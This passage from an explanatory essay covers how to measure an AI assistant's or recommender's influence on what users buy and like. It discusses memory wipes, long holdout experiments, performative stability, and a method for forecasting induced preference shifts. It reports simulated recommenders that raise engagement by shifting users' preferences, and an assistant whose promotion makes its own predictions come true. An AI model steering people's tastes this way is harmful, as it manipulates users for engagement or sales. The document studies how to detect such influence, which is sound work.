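| Never any suggestions | 12 | 32 | Through the user |

Wiping the memory makes the assistant less useful, and users who notice may tell it their usual brand again, which would make the system's share look too small. Freezing the memory on a certain date is less disruptive because the assistant keeps what it has already learned and only stops learning anything new. The company could also rerun stored requests on a copy of the assistant without the memory. That affects nobody and shows whether the assistant would still list the brand first, but not what the user would then buy.

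None of these methods fully separates the two routes, because each strengthens the other. The assistant's memory led to some of the March purchases that helped form the habit by December, and wiping the memory then doesn't undo those purchases. So the 32 points may be more than users would have learned from an assistant that never had a memory. Measuring that would require another group whose assistant had no memory from the start. Even then, a model trained on everyone's choices could carry the brand's popularity from one group to another, as in symbiosis bias.

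### What long experiments have found

The clearest evidence of slow effects comes from Pandora, a music-streaming service. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 21-month experiment that ended in April 2016 and included almost 35 million listeners. Pandora assigned listeners to nine levels of advertising, averaging from 2.7 to 5.0 advertisements an hour, and kept each person at the same level throughout. In the final month, the group with the most advertisements listened for 2.9% fewer hours than the control group, and the group with the fewest listened for 1.8% more.

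These differences grew for about a year and mostly settled after 12 to 15 months. A 1% increase in advertising reduced listening by about 0.02% at the start and 0.07% by the end, so a test of a month or two could have understated the lasting effect by a factor of three. If Pandora had reassigned everyone at random each month, the groups would have had the same mix of past advertising, and even a 21-month test would have shown only the effect of one month's difference.

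Effects on different outcomes can settle at different speeds. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2025) reports a second Pandora experiment, which changed the amount of advertising for more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on listening again took more than a year to stabilise, but the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months. The two Pandora experiments show that the 28-day ChatGPT trial could have ended long before its effects settled. They don't show how quickly a suggested brand becomes a habit, because both concern how people react to interruptions.

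Few companies run tests this long. Sigerson and colleagues based their review on a workshop with 26 participants from 15 online platforms and four universities, who said tests typically last between three days and three months. The participants largely agreed that an effect seldom changes direction later. At Netflix, for example, two weeks of data would have led to the same launch decision as two months of data in 95% of 200 tests. The size of an effect is less stable. Pinterest found that adding badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by 2.5% in the long run.

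The reversals they describe mostly involve the quality of what people see:

- Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.
- YouTube demoted videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout.
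- Facebook sent people only the notifications it considered relevant. They spent less time on the site at first and more after a year.

A similar reversal could affect an assistant whose pushy suggestions sell more this month and drive users away next year.

The finding that reversals are rare rests on a skewed sample, because companies usually stop ordinary tests early when the effects are very large and reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. The participants acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce. They mainly wanted to make the right launch decisions, and the direction of an effect is often enough for that, but an auditor who wants to know how many purchases an assistant caused needs the size of the effect.

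Companies often predict the long-run effect from short-run results. The simplest prediction multiplies the short-run effect by a conversion factor, which would be about three for Pandora's listening hours. Participants said that more elaborate predictions often do little better. But a factor that works for advertisements may fail for notifications, and a company has to run some long experiments to check its predictions. The review deals mainly with recommenders and search engines, and says only that a similar problem may exist for chatbots. An assistant's developer would need its own long holdouts to find the right factor for suggestions.

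### When a retrained model looks optimal

Developers retrain their models on recent behaviour, including behaviour that earlier versions of the model produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe where this can lead. They call a model performatively stable if no other model would fit the data it generates any better:

θ_PS minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS))

A performatively optimal model has the lowest error of all once each model has had its own effect on people:

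θ_PO minimises Risk(θ, D(θ))

In the first formula, the data stay fixed while the developer compares models. In the second, the data change with the model.

Suppose the assistant predicts that a share q of users will buy the coffee, and gives the brand more prominence the higher q is. If the share who actually buy it is 0.12 + 0.8q, then retraining works like this:

1. The first model predicts 12%, the rate without any promotion. It promotes the brand slightly, and 21.6% of users buy it.
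2. The developer retrains the model on those purchases. It now predicts 21.6%, gives the brand more prominence, and 29.3% buy it.
3. Each further round closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 60%. After ten rounds, the prediction is about 55%.

At 60%, the prediction matches the outcome, and retraining no longer changes the model. The developer sees a perfectly calibrated model, although only 12% of users would buy the brand without promotion. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points like this one to echo chambers, because the data there never contradict the model.

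Retraining doesn't always settle down like this. A theorem by Perdomo and colleagues guarantees that it converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how much the slope of the loss changes with the data. Each round leaves at most εβ/γ of the distance to the stable point. In the coffee example, ε is 0.8. If the developer measures loss by squared error, γ and β are both 2, so each round leaves at most 80% of the distance.

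A stable model need not be the most accurate one. At the stable point, the average squared error is 0.24, because the model assigns everyone a 60% probability of buying the brand and 40% don't buy it. If the model predicted that everyone would buy the brand, the extra prominence would lead 92% to buy it, and the error would fall to 0.08. This is the performative optimum in this example, the most accurate model because it steers people the most. A developer who sought better accuracy than the stable point gives would therefore increase the assistant's influence.

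A first-day holdout would reveal the problem at either point, because its members still buy the brand at the 12% rate. A one-week holdout might miss it, because users keep their habits when the promotion stops.

### Forecasting preference shifts before launch

All these designs measure influence after it has happened. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that developers forecast it before they launch a new recommender. Their method has three steps:

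1. Train a model on records of what past recommenders showed people and what they chose. The model estimates each user's current preferences and how those preferences change with what the user sees.
2. Simulate the same users with the new recommender, one choice at a time, and record how their estimated preferences move.
3. Compare this movement with a reference shift, meaning a change in preferences that the developer considers acceptable.

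One reference is the user's initial preferences, unchanged. The other is how those preferences would change if the recommender picked items at random, which the researchers call the natural preference shift. They ask how much the user would have valued the chosen items with the reference preferences instead of the ones the recommender produced. If a recommender has led someone to love horror films, that person's choices score well by their new tastes but badly by their old ones.

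They tested the method on simulated users because they could know the true preferences only in simulation. The table shows the chosen items' total value over ten choices, by each standard. One recommender aimed for immediate engagement and another for engagement over the whole period. A third also aimed for long-term engagement, but its training rewarded items that scored well by the two references.

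| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term engagement with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time of the choice | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Its recommendations had no value when judged by users' initial preferences. Adding the references largely corrected this, but engagement fell by 30%, a large loss for a company that earns money from engagement.

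These tests used the true rules by which the simulated users' preferences changed. When the researchers instead trained and judged the recommenders with a model learned from past choices, the ranking was still correct, but the harmful recommender's total score on the three standards was estimated at 7.2, when the true total was 3.4. The researchers had also designed the simulation so that recommenders would benefit from shifting preferences. The results show that the method can detect manipulation, but not how common manipulation is on real platforms.

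The choice of reference is a value judgement. If the reference is a user's initial preferences, every change is suspect, even when someone discovers good coffee and stops drinking instant. Random recommendations are not really natural, because they depend on what is in the catalogue. If 80 of an assistant's 100 coffees came from one company, random suggestions would also move people towards that company, and the method would count that shift as acceptable. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They present the references as cautious starting points that will sometimes penalise harmless systems, and they don't want a recommender that tries to keep people's tastes fixed.

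No test of the proposal on real users appears to have been published. *SimUSER* (2025) tested a related idea on 50 users simulated by language models. When a recommender showed them only action and horror films, they tended to rate those genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. This may only mean that language models can imitate a known human tendency. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) explains why simulations are so common in this field. Studies of real users depend on platforms' policies and usually cover short periods. Simulations can run for as long as the researcher likes, but they rely on assumptions that may not hold for real people.

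A company with a first-day holdout could partly test the method by using it to forecast what the holdout and the other users would each choose after a year, then comparing the forecasts with their actual choices. Accurate forecasts would support the model of how behaviour changes, although nobody can observe the preferences behind that behaviour directly.
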